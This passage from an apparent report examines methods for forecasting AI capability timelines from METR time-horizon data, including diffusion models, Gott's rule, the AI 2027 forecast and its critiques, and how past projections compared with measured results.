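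### Knowledge of the process

A prior ought to come from something other than the forecaster's taste in curves. The best source is an understanding of what drives the growth and what could stop it. For an epidemic in a population of P people who mix at random, growth in new infections stops when about

P · (1 − 1/R₀)

people have caught the disease, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. This is a third of the population if R₀ is 1.5 and two thirds if it is 3. As Sandberg and colleagues point out, estimates of R₀ are themselves highly uncertain early in an outbreak of a new disease, which is when people most need the forecast.

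For AI, the obvious limits are computing power, training data and money. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander separates what forecasters know about these limits from what they don't. Forecasters know how data centres work and how much they cost to build, and those who study the question in detail think computing power can keep growing at its current rate for another few years. Researchers have kept finding new ways to generate training data when the existing supply looked likely to run out, but nobody knows how long they can keep doing this. It is also unknown why AI models improve so predictably with scale, or whether that will continue.

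The main difficulty is converting these limits on inputs into a forecast of capability. If the time horizon doubles whenever computing power grows by some fixed factor, slower growth in spending lengthens the doubling time but doesn't create a ceiling. Better algorithms could offset part of the slowdown. Even knowing a firm physical limit doesn't establish when it will be reached, as the failed forecasts of peak oil show.

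### Borrowing from similar cases

Marketing researchers face a similar problem when they forecast sales of a new kind of product from its first few years. They usually use the Bass model, a growth curve named after Frank Bass, in which the chance that someone who hasn't yet bought the product will do so now is

p + q·F.

F is the share of eventual buyers who already own the product, p is the rate at which people buy without being influenced by others, and q is the strength of imitation. N, the number of people who will eventually buy, serves as the ceiling and is the hardest parameter to estimate.

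Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* that an unbiased estimate of N, the number of people who will eventually buy a product, needs data from at least about N^(2/3) buyers before its error falls below N itself. For a product that a million people will eventually buy, that means 10,000 buyers, or 1% of the total. But if sales spread by imitation from one person at a steady exponential rate, reaching 10,000 buyers takes two thirds as long as reaching a million. Forecasters therefore have to wait until about two thirds of the time to the sales peak has passed. Even this is optimistic, because the proof assumes that the other parameters are known and that the sales figures contain no errors.

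The same limit applies to epidemics. Baek and colleagues fitted standard epidemic curves to American data on flu-like illness. Two thirds of the way to the peak, about half of their forecasts of its height were still off by more than 50%. When they supplied the final value of N and estimated only the rate of spread, almost 90% of the forecasts were within 50% of the actual height.

A real forecaster doesn't know the final value but can estimate it from other cases. In spring 2020, Baek and colleagues estimated N for parts of the United States where COVID-19 infections had already peaked, then used those estimates to predict N for similar regions at an earlier stage. Early in the outbreak, this gave much better forecasts than fitting each region separately.

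A hierarchical model does this borrowing systematically. Lenk and Rao's *New Models from Old* (1990) uses two layers of priors, one for how the Bass parameters vary between products and one for the uncertainty about that variation. Before a new product has any sales, its forecast is an average based on earlier products, which then adapts as the product's own sales come in. According to the paper, this gives early forecasts, whereas other methods either used an inadequate linear approximation or gave reasonable forecasts only after the inflection point.

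The amount of borrowing depends on how precise the new data are and how much the earlier cases differ. If errors are roughly normal, the new series' own estimate gets a weight of

τ² / (τ² + s²),

where τ is the standard deviation between cases and s is the standard error of the new estimate. Suppose a new AI benchmark suggests six doublings a year with a standard error of 2, while related series average three a year with a standard deviation of 1. The new estimate then gets a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and the combined estimate is 3.6 doublings a year. The doubling time goes from two months to 3.3.

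Borrowing helps only if the earlier cases are informative. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, collected 213 applications from 15 articles, but these were not all independent because several researchers had used the same data. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, tested priors of this kind on 32 household products, from dishwashers to video games. They fitted the Bass model to the first four, six or eight years of sales and forecast up to three years ahead. The table shows the average error for each method.

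| What the forecast used | Average error |
|---|---|
| Early sales only | 34.3% |
| Prior from product category and launch year | 37.8% |
| The same prior plus early sales | 33.1% |
| Prior that also used incubation time | 31.5% |
| That prior plus early sales | 26.1% |

Incubation time is the number of years between a product's invention and its first substantial sales. Products with longer incubation times tended to take longer to reach their sales peak, so knowing the incubation time improved forecasts more than several years of sales data did. A prior based only on category and launch year gave slightly worse forecasts than the early sales figures, and adding it to those figures reduced the error by only about one percentage point.

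Kohli and colleagues included only products that eventually succeeded, partly because failures leave few records. Their priors therefore describe successful products, but a forecaster in year four can't assume that a product will succeed. They also seem to have estimated the priors from the same 32 products they then forecast, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

Choosing similar cases for AI is harder still. METR's estimates for other kinds of intellectual work could help forecasters estimate the growth rate, but they can already do that fairly well from early data. To estimate a ceiling from similar cases, they would need measures of AI capability that have already levelled off. The clearest examples are benchmark scores, which level off near 100% because of how they are scored. Other technologies, such as the 53 that Farmer and Lafond studied, have longer histories,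 but nobody knows whether a limit on the cost of a chemical is any guide to a limit on time horizons.

### The age of the trend

A forecaster who knows nothing about the process and has no similar cases still knows how long the trend has lasted. By a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave it a mathematical form. If someone comes across a process at a random moment in its life, the chance that it has at least Y times its present age still to go is

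1 / (1 + Y).

Gott thought of this at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. He gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander applies the rule to AI as a default for people who distrust detailed forecasts. He dates the start of the present trend to 2019, making it seven years old, and gives a 22% chance that it will end within two years. Gott's formula gives the same figure. With Y = 2/7, the chance that the trend lasts at least two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is 2/9, or 22%. Alexander also says that the trend should continue for another seven years on average, but seven years is the median. The average under this formula is infinite, because very long durations are not rare enough to keep it finite.

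The estimate depends heavily on when the trend began. Dating it from 2017, which Alexander gives as the date of GPT-1, lowers the chance of it ending within the next two years to 18%. If the relevant trend is the faster one that seems to have begun in 2024, it is only two years old and the chance is 50%. The rule predicts only that the trend will change, so either an acceleration or a plateau would count as an ending.

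The physicist Carlton Caves objects to Gott's formula itself in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). He imagines knocking on the wrong door and finding a woman celebrating her 50th birthday. The formula gives her a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. It fails because it ignores what we already know about how long people live.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, explains where the argument goes wrong. The formula is correct for a process picked at random whose age nobody has looked up. Once the age is known, the right calculation is to take the prior for the total duration, rule out everything shorter than the present age, and rescale the rest:

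chance of lasting Y times longer = Π((1 + Y)·a) / Π(a).

Here a is the present age and Π(T) is the prior probability of lasting at least as long as T. This matches Gott's formula only if Π(T) is proportional to 1/T, which is the prior of someone who has no idea whether the process will last minutes or millennia.

In 1999, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog wouldn't live to twice its age. Gott's formula gave each dog an even chance of living that long. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

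Caves accepts the rule for cases with no identifiable time scale. AI progress probably has some, because data centres take a known time to build and companies' budgets have limits. Using even one time scale can change the answer a lot. Suppose that trends like this break down at a constant rate, after three years on average. The seven years the trend has already lasted would then not affect its chance of breaking within the next two, which would be 49%. With an average of 15 years, the chance would be 12%. Alexander's 22% lies between these, but only someone with no view about the average has a reason to prefer it.

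The rule also shouldn't be used to estimate how high a trend will go. If it were applied to the trend's current level instead of its age, the median estimate of the ceiling would be twice that level. S-curves fitted too early tend to give the same estimate. But Sandberg and colleagues note that a trend following an S-curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top, so it is least likely to be halfway up when measured.

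### Averaging over shapes

A forecaster who can't choose between shapes can give each a probability and combine their forecasts. Using the average dates for Moss's straight line and quadratic, the combined date for a one-month horizon is

w · (September 2028) + (1 − w) · (November 2027),

where w is the probability of the straight line. The table shows how the combined dates move with w. The last column gives the probability of reaching 125 years before 2031, which is close to zero on the straight line and, judging from the published interval, about 85% on the quadratic.

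| Straight line : quadratic | One month | 125 years | Chance of 125 years before 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | April 2028 | March 2031 | about 43% |
| 80 : 20 | July 2028 | January 2032 | about 17% |

Changing the weights moves the one-month date by three months and the 125-year date by ten months. It also cuts the probability by more than half, without any change in the data.

The average date can also mislead. With equal weights on the straight line and the quadratic, it is March 2031, which is earlier than almost all of the straight line's forecasts and later than most of the quadratic's. The combined forecast has two peaks, one around the end of 2029 and another in mid-2032, so it is better to report the whole distribution. This is unavoidable once the S-curve gets any weight, because a curve that never reaches the target has no date to average, although it still counts towards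 the probability. With 40% on the straight line, 40% on the quadratic and 20% on the S-curve, the chance of reaching the 125-year target before 2031 is about 34%.

How much weight to give each growth shape remains largely a matter of judgment, because weights calculated from the data are not reliable enough. For METR's 50% horizon, the Akaike weights for an exponential and a hyperbola are nearly even, but they could change if one or two AI models were added or removed. Moss's predictive scores are logarithms of probabilities, so turning a six-point difference directly into odds would favour one shape by about 400 to 1. Those odds would be far too high, because the scores mainly test how well a shape fills gaps in the data already collected. The AI Futures Project's forecasters also rely on judgment when they give extra weight to accelerating growth.

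## From a fitted curve to a predicted date

A fitted growth curve gives the date when a measure reaches some number. To predict an event, such as AI taking over all the coding at an AI company, a forecaster has to choose a threshold, the value at which they expect the event to happen. They also have to assume how growth will change before the measure reaches that threshold, and allow for the difference between test tasks and real work. METR's measurements contain little information about any of these, so much of the predicted date comes from the forecaster's judgment.

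### Choosing a threshold

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplied the dates behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It predicted when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

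Both forecasters set the threshold as an 80% time horizon on METR's tasks. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of working time, and Lifland chose ten years. If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, that difference alone moves the predicted date by 28 months. Lifland's 80% interval for the threshold ran from one month to 1,200 years, and at the same pace the horizon would take more than five years to grow from the low end to the high end.

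Lifland's figure allows for the differences between METR's tasks and real work. He thought a horizon of six months would be enough if the tasks were a fair sample of a company's coding and the best engineers had set the times. He raised that threshold twentyfold because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than most real projects, and the people METR timed were competent but not the best and didn't know the code. On problems in METR's own software, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Jurkovic noted that the people METR timed had a horizon of only about 90 minutes on the same tasks, so AI might overtake people at a lot of coding well before its horizon reached years.

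METR warns that a horizon of months or years has no settled meaning. All of its tasks are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take a person months involve other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI model can replace somebody who gets regular feedback from a manager, or somebody who gets none, and METR has no tasks for testing which.

### Fifteen doublings at two speeds

The growth rule matters at least as much as the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 125 working years of 2,000 hours each, the higher of the two levels for which Moss estimated dates. From Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, that is a factor of about 47,000, or 15.5 doublings. (This uses 50% horizons throughout, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

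If every doubling takes T months, n doublings take n·T. At 4.3 months each, that comes to 67 months, and the horizon reaches the threshold in June 2031. If each doubling takes a fraction r of the time of the one before, the total is

T · (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

With r = 0.9, the 15.5 doublings take about 35 months, which brings the date forward to October 2028. As with the earlier hyperbolic curve, the total time has a finite limit, T/(1 − r), which is 43 months here regardless of the number of doublings.

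This cap makes the starting value nearly irrelevant. The table keeps the same threshold and changes only the horizon at the start.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.3 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 minutes | 15.5 | 67 months | 35 months |
| 32 minutes | 18.8 | 81 months | 37 months |
| 1 minute | 23.8 | 103 months | 40 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 55.7 | 240 months | 43 months |

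A tenfold error in the starting horizon moves the predicted date by 14 months if the doubling time is constant, but by less than three months if each doubling takes less time than the last. Lowering the threshold from 125 years to one month brings the date forward by 45 months in the first case and 17 months in the second.

The two growth parameters now largely determine the date. In the forecast with shrinking doubling times, adding a month to the first doubling delays the date by eight months. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, instead of 10% less, the date moves back by almost 13 months and the cap doubles to 86 months. METR can measure a starting horizon to within a factor of two or so, but its data hardly constrain how fast doubling times will shrink at horizons no AI model has reached.

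### The *AI 2027* calculation

Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, which they treated as exact. They set the doubling time at 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. The 4.5-month figure was a compromise between roughly seven months for METR's trend since 2019, 3.5 months for the few AI models since 2024, and 2.5 months for a separate programming benchmark.

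Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to each taking 10% more. Jurkovic gave these possibilities 50%, 40% and 10%. The table applies each growth rule to their central values.

| Threshold | Doublings from 15 minutes | 10% less time each | Constant | 10% more time each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, 1.5 months | 10.0 | 29 months | 45 months | 72 months |
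| Lifland, 10 years | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months | 168 months |

The growth rule also affects how much Lifland's allowance for real work delays the predicted date. Raising the threshold from six months to ten years delays it by 19 months if the doubling time stays constant, but by less than five months if each doubling takes less time than the last.

They then added about four months for making the AI system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted a little over one month because companies' internal AI models are better than the ones they have released. They repeated the calculation thousands of times, drawing values at random from their intervals, to get a distribution of dates.

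When a forecast mixes growth rules in this way, greater uncertainty about the doubling time can make the predicted median date earlier. Suppose nearly all the runs with a shrinking doubling time finish before any of the runs with a constant one. The shrinking runs make up 45% of Lifland's total, so the overall median falls about a ninth of the way into the constant runs, among the fastest of them. Greater uncertainty about the doubling time makes those fast runs even faster, which moves the median earlier.

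Lifland and Jurkovic also made a second forecast, which accounts for the difficulty of real work by adding calendar time instead of raising the threshold. It starts when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, then adds the months needed for AI to handle large codebases, work without automatic feedback, manage several projects and so on. Leaving out the step for time horizon, Lifland's central estimates add up to about 25 months at the 2024 rate of progress, while those of forecasters from the company FutureSearch add up to 62. Lifland trusted this method more because it made him estimate each gap explicitly, but few of those estimates were based on data.

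### AI that speeds up its own development

The calculation so far leaves out AI's help with AI research, which Lifland and Jurkovic included under every growth rule. They estimated that AI was already making research on better methods about 1.1 times as fast, and Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make it 8.5 times as fast. They counted growth in computing power as the other half of AI progress and assumed that AI did not speed it up. So when research ran at v times its normal speed, overall progress ran at (v + 1)/2 times its normal speed.

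For the period in between, their code used

v = 1.1 · (8.5/1.1)^s,

where s is the share of the path to a superhuman coder already covered. Halfway there, v is 3.06. They had meant to apply this kind of growth only to the part of v above 1:

v = 1 + 0.1 · (7.5/0.1)^s,

which gives 1.87 at the halfway point. The mistake made the median date about nine months too early.

These speed-ups brought the forecast date forward by a year and a half if doubling times shrink, and by almost three years if they don't. With Lifland's central values and no help from AI, the formulas give July 2028 in the first case and July 2031 in the second. The original code, which included AI's help, gave January 2027 and September 2028.

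Lifland's median from this method was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. After they considered factors outside the calculation, Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. The scenario put the superhuman coder in early 2027, close to the time they considered most likely but earlier than either median.

### titotal's critique and the response

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast after going through its code. Much of the critique concerned the rule that each doubling takes 10% less time. The forecasters had set no uncertainty on the starting horizon or on the 10%, which was one of the most influential numbers in the calculation. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already replaced the 15-minute starting horizon with 15 nanoseconds and found that the most likely date for a superhuman coder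 hardly changed.

The forecasters agreed that this looked wrong but argued that the test was unfair. If doublings get faster as AI models become more capable, a less capable model should start with a slower doubling. Starting from a horizon of 7.5 minutes, the next doubling should take five months instead of 4.5, which delays every later date by five months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would take about 16 years.

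This answers the objection about a weaker AI model, but the forecast still depends on the doubling time and the 10%. If METR had overstated every horizon by the same factor, neither the observed doubling time nor the date when the curve goes to infinity would change.

titotal also found the reasons for shrinking doublings weak. One was that the step from a one-month task to a two-month task seems smaller than the step from one day to two. The 10% rule turns this into a precise claim, that the later doubling takes 63% as long as the earlier one, and nobody had measured that. Another was that companies had begun to release AI models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this counts against acceleration, because the older AI models existed well before their release dates and true growth was therefore slower than it looked. The forecasters dropped that argument.

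The forecasters kept the argument that the horizon must eventually become infinite. titotal replied that on the median curve, the horizon would rise from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks. Computing power and data would barely change in that time, and the forecast already counted AI's help with research separately, so it was unclear what would cause the jump.

The forecasters answered that very long tasks depend mostly on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over between tasks. An AI system that can manage a thousand-year project may have little left to learn for a two-thousand-year one. By the end of 2025, they thought they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. Their argument is a reason to expect doublings to speed up at some point, but it doesn't establish when that begins or that 10% is the right rate.

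Running the forecast backwards exposed the programming mistake. titotal extended the research speed-up into the past and got values below 1, which would mean AI was slowing researchers down in 2022. The horizon curves also fitted METR's earlier data badly. Once the forecasters corrected the formula, the curve with shrinking doubling times fitted the past much better, while the curve with a constant doubling time fitted it worse. They admitted that the good fit was partly luck, because they hadn't run the forecast backwards before publishing.

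A graph that the forecasters had shared widely turned out to show a simpler curve drawn to resemble the scenario, not the simulation's output. Each doubling in the curve was supposed to take 15% less time than the last, but they later found an error in that code as well. They apologised for both. However, they argued that the simulation's typical path had lower horizons for 2025 than the graph, so comparing new AI models with the graph had understated the support for their forecast.

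The RE-Bench forecast had the ceiling problem described earlier. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, fitted a logistic curve to the best scores so far, and asked when it would reach 1.5. When titotal let the software estimate the ceiling, the estimate was close to the current score. The simulation didn't use the fitted curve anyway, because each forecaster had entered their own range of dates. The forecasters said the curve had informed those ranges. They clarified the text and left RE-Bench out of their next forecast.

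Finally, titotal drew six curves that could all be said to fit METR's data, given a plausible reason to ignore certain points. Five reached the thresholds for a superhuman coder, at dates ranging from within a year to about ten years away, and the sixth never did. titotal concluded that so few measurements couldn't support such a complicated forecast. The forecasters liked this part of the critique, but replied that people still have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines, and that an explicit calculation combined with judgment is better than judgment alone.

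Lifland revised the forecast in May, largely because of Johnson's comments. The biggest change, letting research get harder as it advances, made the median 13 months later. He also made superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons instead of deciding at the start of each run whether it applied. The revised median was February 2029, and correcting the speed-up formula moved it to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%, and none of that shift came from new measurements of AI models.

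### Effective compute in place of the calendar

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with a new simulation, the AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model's first milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI system that can replace a company's entire coding staff. This milestone is easier to reach than a superhuman coder because its speed and cost requirements are less strict.

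The main change is that time horizons now depend on effective compute instead of the date. Effective compute is the amount of computing power it would take to train an equally capable AI model with present-day methods. It grows when companies use more computing power or find better methods. If a company trains with ten times the computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises thirtyfold.

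The simulation first converts METR's trend from dates to effective compute. It then extends the trend to find the effective compute required to reach the horizon an Automated Coder would need. How soon a company reaches that level depends on its computing power, its staff and how much help it gets from AI. That help follows an S-curve, with the share of coding tasks AI can do rising to 100% at the required level.

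The new simulation can account for a slowdown in investment, because slower growth in computing power or staff delays the Automated Coder. On a curve plotted against the date, the horizon keeps doubling whether or not companies can keep buying more chips. To use the simulation, though, the forecasters have to predict computing power and staff, and their conversion of the trend relies on an estimate of how quickly methods have been improving.

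With Lifland's central values, the new simulation put the superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the *AI 2027* version with shrinking doubling times. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
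| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |
| New parameter values, mainly for the time horizon | 1 year |

Only the last row includes new measurements. About 0.6 years of that row's change came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected. The forecasters say that improvements to the simulation changed their views more than the new evidence did.

They also adjusted the results by judgment. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* forecast and felt it had turned out well. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2030.

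### One parameter and two decades

The old 10% rule survives as a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor, or d. If the first doubling of the horizon takes an amount τ of progress (measured on a logarithmic scale of effective compute), the next takes d·τ, the one after that d²·τ, and so on. A value of 1 means exponential growth in the horizon as effective compute grows, and anything below 1 means superexponential growth. Reaching the threshold takes

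τ · (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d).

The table applies this to the 15.5 doublings from 320 minutes to 125 years, assuming that effective compute grows at a constant relative rate and that the first doubling takes 4.3 months.

| d | Total progress, in first doublings | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 35 months |
| 0.92 | 9.1 | 39 months |
| 0.95 | 11.0 | 47 months |
| 1.00 | 15.5 | 67 months |
| 1.05 | 22.6 | 97 months |

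Lifland's central value for d is 0.92. He chose it partly by guessing how hard various doublings would be, based on his own coding projects, and then working out what d those guesses implied. He guessed that doublings become much easier once tasks take weeks or months. The rule makes them easier from the start, so it is probably too optimistic at short horizons compared with long ones. He kept it because he found no better rule that was as simple.

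In the full simulation, d has an even larger effect than in the table. Kwa wrote in METR's January 2026 note that changing it can move the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050 (2028 to 2049 in a later comment). Slower progress delays substantial help from AI and extends into years when the forecasters expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly. When Kokotajlo switched to a purely exponential trend and left his other values unchanged, his date moved from 2029 to 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the exponential gave 2030.

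Kwa had other doubts about relying on time horizons. He thought a threshold of three years, let alone 125, was far more than AI would need to automate most coding. Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years and had set his own threshold lower. The forecasters replied that they use the horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and that they had wanted to estimate this in other ways too but ran out of time. Even so, d has just as much influence on the forecast, because the effective compute required largely determines the date.

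### What changed in 2026

*AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*, from gentic.news, reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Over the previous three to five months, AI systems had improved more at coding on their own than the forecasters had expected. METR's time horizons, which the forecasters still preferred as evidence despite the measure's flaws, had also kept growing rapidly.

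In December, Kokotajlo had thought a slowdown within a year or two more likely than not, because he too expected the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning to run into limits. He had said he would move his dates earlier if horizons kept growing at the same pace. The direction of his April update followed from that rule, though the rule didn't specify how far to move.

A longer measured horizon can't by itself explain a shift of about a year and a half. In the simplified calculation, starting one doubling higher moves the date 4.3 months earlier at a constant pace, and less than one month earlier if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (d = 0.9). For a shift of a year and a half, the forecasters would also have to expect faster growth from then on, a lower threshold or more help from AI. With d at 0.9, cutting the first doubling time by two months would be about enough.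 The new data therefore affected the dates mainly by changing the forecasters' view of future growth, which still depends on d.

### Forecasting from inputs and uplift

In early 2026, Kwa proposed a simpler forecast that does without a time-horizon threshold. It works with uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the work a company's staff can do. If AI does a share f of the work and people concentrate on the rest, their labour stretches further by a factor of

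uplift = 1 / (1 − f).

An uplift of 1.6 means that AI does 37.5% of the work, and an uplift of 20 means that it does 95%. Kwa assumed that this share, f, follows a logistic curve against the logarithm of effective compute, so the log-odds ln(f/(1 − f)) rise by the same amount each time effective compute grows by a given factor.

Kwa illustrated this by guessing that AI did at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later. On those figures, the log-odds rose by about 0.88 during the year, while effective compute grew about 45-fold. Reaching 95% takes a further rise of 3.46, almost four times as much. If effective compute keeps growing 45-fold a year, AI reaches 95% around the end of 2029. If its logarithm grows half as fast, the date moves to late 2033. Kwa didn't expect the early pace to last, but he thought figures like these were evidence against dates after about 2045.

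Using uplift avoids having to decide how many working years on a test correspond to an automated company, because uplift concerns the work a forecaster cares about. The forecast also directly shows the effect of slower growth in computing power. With the slope Kwa assumed and d equal to 1, AI would do 95% of the work at a horizon of about 14 years, far below the 125 years he had criticised.

But measurements of uplift are even scarcer than measurements of time horizons. The 1.6 figure came from the AI Futures Project's website, and Lifland replied that the site was out of date and should have listed 1.8. If the figure is 1.8, AI did 44% of the work at the start of 2026, the log-odds rose faster during 2025, and the 95% date moves from the end of 2029 to about September 2028. A small correction to one guess changes the date by 15 months because two points a year apart determine the whole slope.

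Kwa's forecast also assumes that later tasks will be as easy to automate as the curve through the early ones implies. Lifland doubted that uplift would narrow the range of dates much, because so little was known about its current level or trend. He also thought the forecast gave too high a probability that AI would do 99% of the work before 2040. Kwa said that he was less certain overall than the calculation implied, and that both approaches needed better data. After talking it over, they agreed that by the end of 2026, direct measurements of uplift could plausibly be a better basis for forecasts than time horizons.

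## How earlier projections have turned out

The curves behind forecasts of full coding automation also predict benchmark scores and time horizons a few months ahead. Enough of those dates have passed to compare the short-term predictions with results, though nobody can check the automation forecasts themselves until their dates arrive.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be scored fairly only if the forecaster chose the measure, date and starting value before the result existed. A backtest imitates this imperfectly, because the analyst often knows roughly what the held-back data look like and can try several methods.

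The forecast and the outcome should also come from the same task suite. Even then, the measured outcome can change. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, with an interval from six to nearly 98 hours, according to Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New AI Task Time Horizon Record*. A correction in March 2026 lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes, METR's current value. People betting on that number would have needed to agree on which version counted.

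The simplest check on interval forecasts is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. About 95% of outcomes should fall inside 95% intervals. But a forecaster could capture every outcome by predicting that each horizon will be between one second and a million years, so a score also has to reward narrow intervals.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. One example is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. If the rule were the absolute difference, |p − o|, the same person would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, and would do better by exaggerating.

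For a 95% interval, a proper score is

width + 40 · (distance by which the outcome misses the interval),

and lower is again better. A wide interval costs a little every time, and a narrow one costs a lot when it misses.

Nguyen and Fithian and Barry both used proper scoring rules to compare success curves, though only on unseen tasks, not on future AI models.

Ten forecasts from one trend are also much less than ten tests. If the slope is too low, all ten will probably be too low. When every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, n forecasts provide about as much evidence as

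n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2. This is why Farmer and Lafond had to simulate whole data sets to judge their thousands of overlapping forecasts.

Asking more people only partly solves the problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so a surprising year for AI would make one whole group look good on most questions.

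### Forecasts that were too slow

One of the earliest organised tests began in 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict AI scores on several benchmarks. Two of them were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. At the time, the best AI model solved about 7% of MATH. For June 2022, the forecasters' central predictions were about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU. The actual scores were about 50% and 68%.

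The MATH forecasters had not expected a score of about 50% until 2025. Google reached it three years early by training a large language model further on mathematical and scientific text, then having it answer each question many times and taking the most common answer. A smooth curve through the earlier scores showed no sign of this. Steinhardt's group made another forecast in 2022. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites it as one of the few to predict the best AI models' scores instead of average ones.

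METR's seven-month doubling time, published in March 2025, also turned out to be too long. The earlier projection from Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the January 2026 suite, and the table adds GPT-5 and the original suite. The projection starts at 60 minutes on the January 2026 suite and 50 minutes on the original suite. The 50-minute figure is from a review of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

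| AI model | Suite | Forecast | Measured | Shortfall in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 1 h 25 min | 2 h 17 min | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 2 h 2 min | 4 h 49 min | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 1 h 42 min | 3 h 34 min | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 2 h 26 min | 5 h 20 min | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | 3 h 5 min | 11 h 59 min | 2.0 |

The original suite is the fairer test of the projections for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, since the trend came from its tasks. The Opus 4.5 projection is about as accurate on one suite as on the other, but the error for GPT-5 is noticeably smaller on the original suite.

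The Opus 4.5 forecast shows why the width of an interval matters. METR's interval for the doubling time, 171 to 249 days, would put the model between 2 hours 8 minutes and 3 hours 1 minute on the January suite. Measured in doublings, that interval's penalty is 0.5 for its width and about 33 for missing the result. An interval that also allowed for errors in the two measured horizons would extend by a factor of about 2.6 either way, include the result, and have a total penalty of 2.8.

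The outcome itself is also hard to measure. A comment under *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* points out that the model passed only about a quarter of the tasks that take two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to 16 hours. A curve that can only fall as tasks get longer can't match both rates, so it ends up between them.

Part of the shortfall could come from an error in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. That error would add the same number of doublings to all three shortfalls on the January suite, whereas a wrong slope would make them grow with time. The shortfalls for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are almost equal, so the evidence for a wrong slope depends heavily on Opus 4.6. With Barry's figure of 7 hours 11 minutes for private tasks, Opus 4.6's shortfall would be 1.2 doublings, about the same as the other two.

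The result for Claude Mythos Preview makes it more likely that the seven-month slope was wrong. At seven months per doubling, the forecast time horizon for its release in April 2026 was about 3 hours 45 minutes. METR's estimate was at least 16 hours, which is at least two doublings higher. A four-month doubling time, which came closer for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, also comes closer for GPT-5. On the January suite, it gives a forecast of 2 hours 33 minutes, which is inside METR's interval of roughly two to eight hours.

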